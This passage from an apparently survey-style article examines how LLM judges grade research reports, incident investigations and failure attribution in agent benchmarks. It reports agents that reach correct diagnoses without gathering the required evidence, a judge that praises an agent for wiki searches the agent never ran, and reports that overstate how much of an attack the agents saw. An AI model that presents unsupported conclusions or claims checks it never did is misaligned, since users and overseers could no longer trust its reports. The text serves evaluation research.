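Early benchmarks, from 2025, scored reports on broad qualities. DeepResearch Bench, for example, set 100 PhD-level problems and scored the reports on comprehensiveness and depth, among other things. According to *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), language models produced both the benchmark's detailed criteria and the reference reports it used for comparison, which makes the evaluation somewhat circular.

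In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025), an LLM judge marked reports from 0 to 4 on comprehensiveness, coherence, clarity, insight and overall quality. Its marks differed from the mean of three experts' marks by an average of 0.72 points. The four systems' overall marks ranged only from 2.93 to 3.54, so the typical error on one report was larger than the gap between the best and worst systems. The error would probably be larger on new reports, because the researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions to match the experts on the same 120 reports. The marks were also hard to interpret, since Gemini had the lowest overall mark but came first or second on three of the other four qualities.

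Sharma and colleagues replaced broad marks with 2,593 criteria for 101 requests. People wrote all the criteria, and the benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of work, or over an hour per criterion. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, and those weighted 4, 5, −4 or −5 are mandatory. The score is the points earned divided by the sum of the positive weights, as in HealthBench, but a criterion that the report partly satisfies counts for half its weight.

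Suppose a town council asks whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and a judge grades the agent's report as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the lifetime costs of both kinds of bus | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Estimates how much range the batteries lose in winter | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Describes a similar town's experience | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Considers the resale value of the old buses | 1 | 0 | 0 |
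| Presents an expired subsidy as still available | −3 | 1 | −3 |

The report scores 6/12, or 50%. If the judge may answer only yes or no, and partial satisfaction counts as no, it scores 4/12, or 33%. The council can't tell from either figure that the report is weak on winter range, a mandatory criterion. Without partial credit, Gemini's score fell from 67.7% to 61.5%, OpenAI's from 66.4% to 59.7% and Perplexity's from 56.6% to 48.7%, but their ranking stayed the same.

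Huang and colleagues automated the writing of criteria. They started from 48 Wikipedia articles, such as the one on roguelikes, a genre of dungeon-exploring video games. Claude Opus 4.8 selected related articles up to three links away, wrote research requests about the wider topic and turned each link into a criterion. One criterion requires the report to mention that the game Rogue inspired a later game called Hack. The benchmark has 144 requests with an average of 306 criteria each, and cost about $11 per request to build. Judging a report on all its criteria costs 27 cents, or less than a tenth of a cent per verdict.

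### Do more criteria help?

More criteria did not bring scores closer to experts' opinions in a test by Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*. Their benchmark applies the same 101 criteria to every report, whatever its topic. Five LLM judges graded 45 reports in four ways, each of which added something to the one before, and two experts in the subject rated each report:

| What the judges received | Correlation with experts | Agreement with experts on pairs of reports | Agreement among judges (intraclass correlation) |
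|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to rate overall quality | 0.63 | 68% | 0.48 |
| Broad dimensions added | 0.66 | 77% | 0.37 |
| 101 criteria added | 0.64 | 76% | 0.38 |
| An expert's notes on the task added | 0.73 | 84% | 0.56 |

Splitting the dimensions into 101 criteria made almost no difference. The scores improved when the judges also received notes on what a good report about that question should contain. This fits the results on medical answers and exam questions, where judges also did better with material specific to the question. Fixed criteria are still useful for comparing an agent's weaknesses across topics. Scoring with them showed, for instance, that reports often don't state what they cover and leave out.

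The weight of each criterion can matter more than the number of criteria. Huang and colleagues had annotators with PhD-level training rate 72 reports, six for each of 12 requests, for breadth, depth and overall quality. The researchers then calculated several scores from the same set of LLM verdicts and compared each score's ranking of the six reports with the annotators' ranking. They used Kendall's tau:

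tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.75 means that about 88% of pairs are in the same order, and a tau of 0.5 means 75%.

| Score calculated from the verdicts | Annotators' rating | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Overall coverage, which combines breadth and depth | Overall quality | 0.751 |
| Average coverage at one, two and three links | Overall quality | 0.615 |
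| Share of all criteria met | Overall quality | 0.508 |
| Breadth score | Breadth | 0.696 |
| Share met of the ten criteria nearest the topic | Breadth | 0.643 |
| Depth score | Depth | 0.727 |
| Share met of the criteria three links away | Depth | 0.488 |

The simple share of criteria met did badly, probably because 80% of the criteria are three links from the topic. Counting them equally lets remote details dominate the score. The breadth score avoids this by giving a link's own criterion 60% of the weight and everything beyond it 40%:

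breadth of a branch = 0.6 × its own criterion + 0.4 × average breadth of its sub-branches

In a tree with three full levels, the first level therefore has 60% of the weight, the second 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% and the third 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The ten criteria nearest the topic count for more than the other 296 combined. Those ten alone ranked reports by breadth almost as well as the full set (0.643 compared with 0.696), and with so few reports the difference could be due to chance. However, they left 16% of pairs tied, compared with less than 1% for the full score.

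The remaining criteria are more useful for diagnosis. Huang and colleagues applied the same criteria to the material that seven models retrieved and to the reports the models then wrote. Qwen3.7 Plus retrieved material with a breadth score of 52.9, close to the best model's 55.0, but its reports scored only 33.8. Its developers would gain more by improving how it writes up its findings than how it searches.

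### When judges disagree about criteria but agree on rankings

*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest comparison of two judges. The researchers collected 3,079 Chinese financial reports and identified the questions that analysts repeatedly address in each of 99 types of research. They divided these questions into 8,160 yes-or-no checkpoints. For a report on an oil and gas producer, the checkpoints include whether the report names competing firms and whether it gives comparable figures for them.

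Ten agents each wrote up to 99 reports, and two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, graded them separately. The judges agreed on 85.4% of 81,469 verdicts (kappa = 0.71). GPT-6-luna scored reports 8.0 points lower on average, but the judges ranked the agents similarly (tau = 0.87), ordering only three of the 45 pairs of agents differently. All three pairs were among the agents ranked third to seventh, whose scores were within 1.5 points of one another.

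Each agent's score was based on about 8,000 verdicts, but close results remain uncertain. Both judges ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first and GLM-5.3 second, but the gaps of 2.0 and 1.0 points could be due to chance. The 95% interval for tau is also wide, from 0.56 to 0.96.

Agreement was much worse on flaws in argument. The same judges applied ten general rules about errors such as overstated causes and missing steps in reasoning, and their median kappa was 0.16. These are the results for the checkpoints and five of the rules:

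| What the judges assessed | Kappa for single verdicts | Tau for agent rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Content checkpoints | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Whether a reader can check key calculations | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Overstated causal claims | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Support for the scope and certainty of conclusions | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Treatment of conflicting evidence and uncertainty | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Whether sources are qualified to support the claims | 0.04 | −0.04 |

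The checkpoints describe what to look for, while the rules leave each judge to decide what counts as "overstated". The gap may also arise because the judges used different levels of reasoning effort and because kappa is often low when one answer is rare. When the researchers ranked agents by how often any rule flagged them, tau was 0.53, so the judges disagreed on the order of about ten of the 45 pairs of agents.

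Agreement on individual verdicts did not reliably predict agreement on rankings. On the treatment of conflicting evidence, one judge flagged 706 questions and the other flagged 193, with only 41 in common, yet they ranked the agents similarly. Both judges may have reacted to a general trait, such as a confident writing style, without finding the same flaws. Similar rankings are therefore weak evidence that either judge's flags are right. Each of these taus is also a rough estimate because it is based on only ten agents.

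Rao and Callison-Burch found less agreement when they used Autorubric to grade three agents on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 78.5% of 2,793 verdicts, for a kappa of 0.53. Both ranked Google's agent first, OpenAI's second and xAI's third, so Gemini, which cost about $18 compared with $112 for Sonnet, would have been enough for this ranking.

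But three agents can be ranked in only six orders, so the match is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The benchmark's original judge had put OpenAI's agent narrowly first. The two judges ranked the agents in the same order on only 15 of the 65 individual questions (23%), compared with about 17% for random orderings.

The judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, such as whether a report weighs a method's limitations, compared with 21.5% of verdicts overall and about 15% for criteria that required lists. They disagreed on 36.7% of verdicts about numerical requirements, but there were only 30 of these. They agreed least about the top-ranked agent, with a kappa of 0.40, and most about the lowest-ranked, with 0.65, so grading may become harder as agents improve.

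### Changing the criteria instead of the judge

The choice of criteria can alter a ranking more than the choice of judge. Wang and colleagues kept one judge's verdicts but counted only the questions addressed in the single expert report behind each task. Scores rose by 10.5 points on average, and the new ranking had a rank correlation (tau) of only 0.60 with the original. Having fewer questions explains only part of the change in ranking, since random selections of the same number of questions gave an average tau of 0.81.

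A single expert report typically covered 54% of the questions that recur in its type of research. A benchmark based on one report per task therefore depends heavily on what one analyst chose to discuss. Ten reports together covered 96% of the questions and produced a ranking with a tau of 0.95.

Huang and colleagues changed the model that wrote the criteria, using Kimi K2.6 to rebuild ten of the tasks. The scores of four agents fell by 12 to 18 points. The agents' order stayed the same, but Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. A Claude model had built the original benchmark, which may therefore have favoured Claude slightly, although ten tasks are too few to be sure.

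Rankings also depend on how much agents write, since a longer report has more chances to meet a criterion. In the financial benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the longest reports. In comparisons between reports of similar length on the same task, it won 52% of the time, while GLM-5.3 won 60%. Adding 40% irrelevant text produced no detectable gain, so padding alone did not seem to help, though the test could only rule out gains above about three points.

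Huang and colleagues also asked seven models to aim for 1,200 words. The gap between the best and worst scores narrowed from 17 points to 11, so some of the original gap came from differences in length. The same three models still scored highest, but in a different order.

### Independent verdicts and endorsements

People can check an LLM judge by giving their own verdicts or by saying whether they endorse the judge's. Endorsement is quicker, but it can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose a careful reader could accept either verdict on 20 of 100 criteria, and the judge is right about the other 80. A reviewer who sees the judge's reasons might endorse all 100 verdicts. A person working independently would probably match only about half of the 20 borderline verdicts, which would put overall agreement at about 90%. A second judge that gave the opposite verdict on all 20 could also have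 every verdict endorsed.

Huang and colleagues had two annotators label each of 3,695 criteria across 12 reports without seeing each other's labels or the LLM judges' verdicts. A third annotator settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two had a kappa of 0.841. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three LLM judges, reached a macro-F1 of 0.893 against the final labels on a yes-or-no scale, and 0.806 with a category for partial satisfaction.

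The same model did much worse on the criteria of Sharma and colleagues, with a macro-F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 for yes-or-no verdicts and about 0.56 with the partial category. This is probably because the Wikipedia criteria each require a specific fact, while many of theirs concern needs that the user never stated or how well the report combines its sources. Yes-or-no agreement also depended on how the criteria were worded. Adding short examples raised it by one to three points, but having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by about 20.

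A human check of the financial benchmark was less reassuring. One of its authors, a graduate student in finance, judged 300 checkpoints without seeing the two LLM judges' verdicts. The sample deliberately included many disputed verdicts. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that the student would agree with one judge on 81% of all verdicts and with the other on 78%. The two judges agreed with each other more often, on 85%.

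The author found 22% of the items that both judges had marked as missing from a report. Comparing the two judges could not reveal these possible errors. Some may not be errors, though, because the author read every passage that either judge had selected and may have seen text that one of them missed. The author also compared 20 pairs of reports and preferred one report in 13 of them. The benchmark gave the preferred report the higher score in eight of those 13, where chance would give six or seven. The sample is tiny, but this is the benchmark's only direct test against a person's preference between whole reports.

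### What a list of criteria leaves out

A rubric written in advance can reward only what its author expected. Huang and colleagues took all their criteria from links in Wikipedia, so an agent that discovered a connection missing from Wikipedia would get no credit for it. Meanwhile, a report on the origins of roguelikes lost credit for not explaining seeds, the starting values some games use to generate their worlds, although the user had not asked about them and the researchers call the point optional. A broad mark for insight, like the one Fan and colleagues used, can reward an original idea, but only if the judge recognises it.

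A report can also meet criteria about content despite bad reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' completeness score, a report earns credit for comparing a company with named competitors, even if they are the wrong ones. The researchers report flaws in argument separately and exclude them from the score because their judges agreed poorly about them.

Penalties have a similar limit, since they cover only the mistakes that somebody predicted. The financial benchmark penalizes plausible substitutes, such as an industry average instead of a comparison with named firms, but these penalties applied in only about 1% of cases. The Wikipedia benchmark has no penalties, so an invented statistic doesn't lower an agent's score unless it contradicts one of the criteria.

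Han and colleagues found a case where relying on a rubric alone would have been misleading. They tested three models with and without web search. All three scored higher without it on each of the five qualities that the rubric measured, including the soundness of their analysis. A separate check of the reports' claims against their sources gave the opposite result:

| Model | Analysis, no search | Analysis, with search | Source support, no search | Source support, with search |
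|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.21 | 6.05 | 2.11 | 5.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.70 | 5.14 | 2.27 | 6.92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.32 | 4.44 | 1.14 | 5.10 |

The low scores for source support don't prove that the reports written without search were false, since a model that can't search has few sources to cite. But a grader who used only the rubric would have ranked those reports above ones whose claims a reader could check. Both parts of the evaluation together cost about 50 cents to a dollar per report, so there is little reason to skip the claim check.

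## Incident investigations that reach the right answer without the evidence

When a computer system fails, engineers do root cause analysis to find out why. They can usually establish the cause, whereas two good research reports can disagree. An agent doing root cause analysis reads alerts, logs (messages that programs record as they run) and metrics (measurements such as response times), then reports what broke. Researchers often test such agents by breaking the system themselves, so they can check the report against a known answer. They can score the investigation separately by checking whether the agent gathered the evidence its answer needed.

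The two scores often differ. On one benchmark, GPT-5 named the right component and fault in about two thirds of cases, but in nearly half of those it had not collected all the evidence the benchmark required.

### Scoring the evidence

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced that benchmark in *Cloud-OpsBench*. They injected faults into two demonstration applications, an online shop and a train-ticket service. For each of 754 cases, they saved the output of 12 diagnostic tools, so every agent investigates the same recorded incident. Annotators then listed about three facts per case that an investigation should establish, along with every tool result that would establish each fact.

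In one case, the shop's currency service received no requests because the routing rule looked for a label that the service's programs lacked. The annotators listed four facts:

- **A:** no running program is receiving the service's requests.
- **B:** the routing rule requires the label.
- **C:** the programs do not have the label.
- **D:** the application's configuration file shows both the rule and the programs' labels.

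The evidence is complete if the agent establishes A and either D or both B and C. A coverage score gives partial credit by averaging over facts that are all required and taking the best score among alternatives. An agent that establishes only A and B gets:

coverage = (1 + max(0, (1 + 0) / 2)) / 2 = 0.75

A second score, evidence closure, is 1 if the evidence is complete and 0 otherwise, so this agent scores 0 even if it names the right fault. A program can calculate both scores from the trace without an LLM judge.

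In another case, an agent correctly reported that the shop's product catalogue contained an artificial delay. It had seen the 90th-percentile response time rise from 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds and had found no relevant error messages, but it never opened the source code, which contained a three-second pause. Network delays and overloaded processors can also slow a service, so the agent had not shown that the code was to blame. Its coverage was one third and its closure score was zero.

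Grading only the final answer would have given this run full marks. A judge reading only the report would probably have done the same, since the diagnosis was right and the measurements were real. Checking whether the trace supported each claim could have caught the missing evidence, but only as one unsupported claim among several.

### Right answers and complete evidence

These are the results for GPT-5 and a much smaller model on the shop's cases, partly calculated from the reported totals:

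| Diagnosis | Evidence | GPT-5 | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Complete | 35% | 33% |
| Right | Incomplete | 33% | 9% |
| Wrong | Complete | 4% | 22% |
| Wrong | Incomplete | 28% | 36% |

GPT-5 was right more often (68% versus 42%), but Qwen3-14B collected complete evidence more often (55% versus 39%), so ranking the two by evidence would reverse their order. Qwen3-14B took 14 steps on average, while GPT-5 took fewer than six. An agent that runs many queries is more likely to find the required facts, whether or not it understands them, and neither evidence score penalises extra queries.

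Diagnoses were still correct more often when the evidence was complete. GPT-5 was right in 90% of the runs with complete evidence and 54% of the others, while Qwen3-14B was right in 60% and 20%. Some of this difference probably arises because some faults make both the evidence and the answer easier to find.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) suggests why an agent might have the evidence and still be wrong. In its tests of scientific agents, the decisive evidence appeared in most sessions. The agents could pick it out once told what to expect under each competing cause, but they could not work out what to expect themselves. They could also restore a system's behaviour without identifying what was wrong, so a successful repair is weak evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

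An agent with incomplete evidence may still have had grounds for its diagnosis. Wang and colleagues audited 100 runs by three models in which the agent reached the right diagnosis with incomplete evidence. In 73, the agent stopped at a telling error message or event without tracing it to the faulty setting. In 22, the evidence did not rule out other causes. In the remaining five, the agent had established the cause in a valid way that the annotators had not listed.

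An error message that points to the fault is reasonable evidence, so only the 22 look like guesses. If the same shares hold for GPT-5 alone, it guessed correctly in about 7% of the shop's cases, rather than 33%. The researchers use a stricter standard because an engineer should confirm the faulty setting before changing it. That makes sense for approving a repair, but it overstates how often the agent was lucky. For coding agents, the figures vary widely by model. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study, AgentLens, in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the runs that passed their tests reached the right code through chaotic or unverified work.

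More complete investigations used more tokens. Running the model GLM-5.1 in the coding tool Codex instead of a simple agent loop raised evidence closure on the shop's cases from 68% to 83% and correct diagnoses from 81% to 86%, but the agent used 2.3 times as many tokens. On the train-ticket service, closure rose from 38% to 81% and correct diagnoses from 55% to 67%, with 1.6 times as many tokens.

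### Measuring whether a report points the right way

Nobody plants the cause of a real incident, but engineers often establish it afterwards. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Diviner*, describe an agent that has assisted with several thousand incidents at Meta. After engineers have dealt with an incident, an LLM judge compares the agent's trace with their reviewed account and gives three separate scores:

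| Score | What earns credit | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Exact cause | Naming the specific mechanism behind the failure | Restating symptoms or naming only the affected component |
| Direction | Narrowing the search towards the right subsystem or mechanism | Guessing broadly, or ruling something out without current evidence |
| Groundedness | Basing claims and changes of hypothesis on valid, cited evidence | Adding unsupported details, or treating a failed query as proof that nothing is there |

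Scoring direction makes part of actionability measurable, because the judge can compare where the report would send an engineer with where the fault was. By contrast, advice that is entirely wrong can pass under Drammeh's formula if it is feasible and specific. A report that points to the right subsystem can also earn credit for direction without finding the exact cause, and it spares the engineer from searching every subsystem.

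However, direction measures only the diagnosis, not the recommended action. The outage report is right that the database ran out of connections, which narrows the search, but it recommends rolling back a healthy service. A judge might give it some credit for direction even though nobody should follow its advice.

To validate the judge, two experts independently scored a sample of investigations without knowing the judge's scores or which version of the agent had carried out each investigation. After the experts settled their disagreements, the researchers compared the agreed scores with the judge's. This is a stronger check than asking experts to endorse the judge's verdicts. But Ghosh and colleagues give no figure for how closely the judge agreed with the experts, or the experts with each other, so it is hard to know how much weight to give small differences in scores.

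Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of scored investigations and a useful direction in 60%, and its groundedness averaged 80%. If every exact diagnosis also counted as a useful direction, 15% of investigations gave a useful direction but not the exact cause, and 40% gave engineers no useful lead despite the high average groundedness.

The scores also varied by type of failure. For failures caused by experiments on the live system, Diviner found the exact cause in 25% of cases and a useful direction in 36%. The researchers attribute these results partly to missing data, since the agent needs a history of when each experiment started and whom it affected. The breakdown is more useful to developers than the overall score because it helps them decide which data to provide next.

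A controlled comparison on past incidents shows how the three scores can move separately. The first row is calculated from the differences that the researchers report:

| Agent | Exact cause | Direction | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude without Diviner | 19% | 39% | 68% |
| Diviner with Claude | 30% | 44% | 65% |
| Diviner with Codex | 31% | 47% | 74% |

Adding Diviner to Claude raised its score for exact causes by 11 points (95% interval 3 to 20), while the changes in its direction and groundedness scores could be due to chance. The two Diviner versions were almost equal on exact causes but nine points apart on groundedness. A team that compared only their right answers would have missed that difference.

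A useful lead also has to arrive in time. In a recent subset of about 100 incidents, Diviner typically produced its first useful hypothesis after seven minutes and its final conclusion after about 15. Teams that had given Diviner their own diagnostic procedures resolved incidents in about half the time when they used it. This comparison was between incidents with and without Diviner and was not randomised, so it does not show that reports with better direction scores lead to faster repairs.

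### Which reasoning failures matter

A judge that examines the investigation will find many flaws, some much more important than others. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, January 2026) reports on 48,000 simulated diagnoses by six open models. The models either answered in a single pass, alternated between reasoning and tool calls, or made a plan and then carried it out. Each run produced three ranked hypotheses about the cause.

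GPT-5 checked 3,073 of the traces for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of these and reported a kappa of 0.92. That figure may be too high if they could see GPT-5's labels as they worked.

The researchers compared how often diagnoses were right in traces with and without each failure. Four failures had the clearest association with wrong diagnoses:

- fixing on one explanation too early, which they call anchoring
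- repeating earlier work without making progress
- choosing evidence arbitrarily
- keeping a belief that later evidence contradicted

When any of these failures occurred, the share of correct diagnoses was at least 15 percentage points lower, and at least 45% lower in relative terms. For example, if 40% of diagnoses were right without the failure, at most 22% would be right with it. Decision 12 in the outage is an example of anchoring because the agent settled on the payment service before examining the reporting job.

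Two other failures were associated with more correct diagnoses: blaming the component that reported a symptom instead of the one that caused it, and relying on weak evidence. Riddell and colleagues attribute this odd result to their scoring, which counted a run as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right and as flawed if any of them contained the failure. An agent with a sound first hypothesis might add two weak ones because the task required three, and the run would then count as both correct and flawed.

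Excessive speculation was associated with more correct diagnoses when agents alternated between reasoning and tool calls, but with far fewer when they planned first. In the planning runs, about 81% of the speculative traces also had a technical breakdown, such as reaching the step limit, compared with under 1% in the other workflow. The breakdowns may therefore explain the wrong diagnoses better than the speculation does.

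Reasoning failures were generally less strongly associated with wrong diagnoses in the two agentic workflows than in the single-pass one. The researchers suggest that working in several steps dilutes the effect of any one mistake. The difference may also be partly arithmetic, because some models were right so rarely as agents that a reasoning failure could hardly lower their accuracy further. On one dataset, the smallest model included the right location among its three hypotheses 31% of the time in a single pass and only 5% when it planned first. The agentic traces also contained slightly more kinds of failure, and the agents were often no more accurate, so the weaker association is not good evidence that agents recover from their mistakes.

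Traces contained about five of the 16 failures on average, however the model worked. A judge that rejected every run with a flaw would therefore reject many correct diagnoses. Because a flawed step doesn't always lead to a wrong diagnosis, a list of flaws isn't enough to identify the step that caused one.

### What a judge misses without the trace

The security benchmark LEGION measures both the attack events an agent finds and the findings in its report. In scenarios with malicious browser extensions, agents found 49% of the attack events, but their reports contained 68% of the expected findings. This gap does not prove that agents invented anything, because the two figures count different things and one finding can draw on several events. But someone who read only the reports would overestimate how much of the attack the agents had seen, and might fail to remove all of it.

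Neither measure penalises false alarms. Without a prescribed strategy, GPT-5.6 Luna found slightly more of the attack events than GPT-5.6 Terra (88% vs. 83%) and reported slightly more of the expected findings (91% vs. 89%). But only 52% of the addresses and domains that Luna listed as signs of the attack were genuine, compared with 75% for Terra. Amouyal and colleagues therefore also score the share of reported signs that are genuine. A security team that ignored this score might choose Luna and then spend much of its time investigating activity unrelated to the attack.

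A judge that doesn't see the trace can also credit the agent with searches it never ran. In Flynt's example, the document the agent never retrieved was a page in a simulated company's internal wiki. The agent was asked whether someone had created the page on 2 March, and it wrongly said no and gave a fluent explanation. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer at 0.90 and praised the agent for checking all the wiki activity on that date, which it had not done. ChatGPT-5.5 scored the answer at 0.85.

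The judges received only the question and the agent's answer. Flynt's software, which also had the trace and a list of places to search, scored the answer at 0 and the investigation at 0.273. This answer was both wrong and unsupported, unlike the correct diagnoses with missing evidence. Flynt did not repeat the test with judges that could read the trace, so the example shows how much the trace matters but not how well LLM judges could use it.

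A perfect score can have the same weakness. *HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for US Department of Energy sites that predicts the hazards of planned work from records of past incidents. GPT-4 compared 20 of the system's reports with their work plans and rated them from 1 to 5. Accuracy averaged 5.0, while completeness and specificity averaged 3.0. The researchers concluded that retrieving past incidents effectively prevents unsupported claims.

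The test cannot support that conclusion. A work plan describes the job ahead, so GPT-4 could not use it to confirm what a report says about past incidents. It would have needed the incident records. Das and colleagues also report no human ratings to compare with GPT-4's. Nearly every report must have received the top mark of 5, so the accuracy score cannot separate better reports from worse ones.

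### More than one sound route

Anthropic's objection to checking for fixed steps also applies to incident investigations, since reliable investigators can follow different evidence to the same cause, as Ghosh and colleagues point out. LEGION's results offer some support for this concern, because agents that chose their own steps did significantly better than a fixed sequence of tool calls based on experts' playbooks. A grader that rewarded closeness to the playbook could have marked down the better investigations.

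The first version of Cloud-OpsBench compared agents' runs with experts' reference runs, while the revised version accepts any listed combination of evidence. The audit suggests that this works well, since only five of the 100 runs had used a valid combination that was missing from the list. Giving those five credit would change the closure rates by less than two percentage points. But the annotators could search every saved tool result in a frozen system with a known fault, whereas nobody could list all the valid evidence in advance for a live system.

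The benchmark also scores whether an agent collects evidence in the expected order, which is harder to justify as a measure of quality. On the shop's cases, GPT-5's coverage fell from 0.70 to 0.62 when facts had to come in order. An agent that finds a faulty setting before confirming the symptom may still draw the right conclusion from both.

Flynt's method also lets the agent choose its own route, but its list of required checks can have gaps. The software drafts the list from an observed run, and a person then corrects it. If the shop used the outage run, the draft would not require examining the reporting job, because the agent never examined it. The person correcting the list would have to notice the omission.

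## Naming the agent and step behind a failed run

Developers who know that a run failed still have to find where to intervene. Researchers call this failure attribution, and it usually means identifying which agent was responsible and at which step. Most of the systems they study are teams of agents, for example one that plans, one that browses the web and one that runs code, so naming the agent narrows the search to one set of instructions and tools.

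Judge models have become much better since 2025 at naming the step that caused a run to fail, but on the best-known test they still get it wrong at least half the time. Some of those wrong answers may not be real mistakes, because people often disagree about which step to blame.

### Three ways to search a log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When test. It contains 184 failed attempts to answer questions that require tools such as a web browser. In 126 of them, a program had assembled a team of agents for the question. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts read the logs and labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, which took 84 hours, or almost half an hour per run.

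The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the same agent and step in three ways:

- **Whole log:** the judge reads everything and names the agent and step in one answer.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Halving:** the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

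These are the results from May 2025, averaged over tests with and without the correct answer to the question:

| Procedure | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One | Tokens, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 52.7% | 13.0% | 54.3% | 4.4% | 17,106 |
| Halving | 37.1% | 20.3% | 44.0% | 6.9% | 34,659 |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 20.4% | 33.6% | 7.9% | 87,720 |
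| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% | – |

Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent behind a failed run, probably because the judge could compare all the agents before deciding. Checking the log step by step used five times as many tokens, and with that method a single false alarm ends the search.

There is only limited evidence that the step-by-step procedure is better at naming the step behind a failure. On Magentic-One, its advantage was about two runs out of 58. On the assembled teams, it was 13 points when the judge was given the correct answer to the question, but less than 2 points otherwise. Developers have that answer when they test an agent, but usually not when a customer uses it.

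Zhang and colleagues also combined two procedures, using the whole log to name the agent and then checking only that agent's steps. This found the step in 12.3% of the Magentic-One runs but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the whole log once.

A developer may only need to know roughly where a run went wrong. If an answer within five steps of the labelled step counts as correct, the whole-log procedure scores 43% on Magentic-One. However, that window spans 11 steps, about a third of a typical run.

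Totals over many runs were more dependable than single verdicts. All three procedures correctly identified the agent that the experts blamed most often, the web-browsing agent. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault that those totals don't show. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a call by the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, and the run crashed. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

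The experts had blamed agents other than the orchestrator, mostly the web-browsing agent, for 21 of those 25 failures. That agent may well have made a mistake before the crash, but developers who relied on the totals would work on web browsing and leave the crash unfixed.

### Newer judges and better procedures

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven newer models on the 126 assembled-team runs, using the whole-log procedure. Eight named the exact step in 33.3% to 45.2% of runs. GPT-5.5 did best, but its lead over the next three could be due to chance. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated tests.

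Going through a run step by step or by halves did not help most of these models, but cheaper models may still benefit. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B on nearly the same runs, and all three did 5 to 8 points better step by step.

A more elaborate procedure can make up for an old model. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o work out which steps used information from which others, then trace the wrong answer backwards. It also looked for loops in which the agents made no progress. From these it picked at most four suspects and considered whether correcting each one would have saved the run.

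This raised GPT-4o's step accuracy from 15.9% to 50.0% on the assembled teams and from 5.2% to 32.8% on Magentic-One. Its accuracy in naming the agent was still higher, at 66.7% and 74.1%.

Part of the gain may come from learning how the experts assign blame. The procedure includes rules for dividing blame, for instance between an agent that writes a bad plan and one that carries it out, and such rules can bring a judge closer to the experts' labels without making it better at finding causes. The procedure also seems to suit GPT-4o in particular, since the newer Qwen3.5-397B reached only 39.7% with it on the assembled teams.

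### What the log leaves out

The Who&When logs record what each agent wrote, but not everything it had read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that in at least 21% of the runs, this makes it impossible to assign the blame reliably. They collected 220 new failed runs with each agent's full input, the tool results, and a description of the system and its settings. Then they removed parts of the record and measured how well a judge did with the whole-log procedure:

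| What the judge could read | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 62% | 28% |
| Everything except the system description | 55% | 21% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 54% | 18% |
| Only the agents' outputs | 51% | 16% |

An agent's inputs let an evaluator tell whether it ignored a fact or never received it. If the outage trace did not include the list of both programs, decision 12 might look reasonable.

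Fuller logs are also longer, and here the step-by-step procedure did worse than reading everything at once (16.7% against 28.1%). The researchers suspect that the accumulated text became too long for the model to use well.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One's runs. The judge identified the right step in 52% of cases when the mistake was in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it was in the first third. An early mistake often becomes visible only after later work has failed, so a judge tends to pick the later step.

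### Three definitions, three different steps

Researchers define the step that caused a failure in different ways. A run in *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. A customer asks an airline's agent to change a booking and, if $200 will cover it, to upgrade to business class. Upgrading both flights would cost $408, so the customer asks about upgrading only the outbound one. The airline requires the same class on every flight in a booking.

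| Step | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 9 | Searched for flights without applying the customer's preferred hours, but found a suitable one anyway |
| 13 | Left a $30 insurance fee out of its cost estimate |
| 25 | Offered to upgrade only the outbound flight |
| 27–43 | Tried to book this, failed, blamed the payment and tried other ways to pay |
| 45 | Gave up and transferred the customer to a person |

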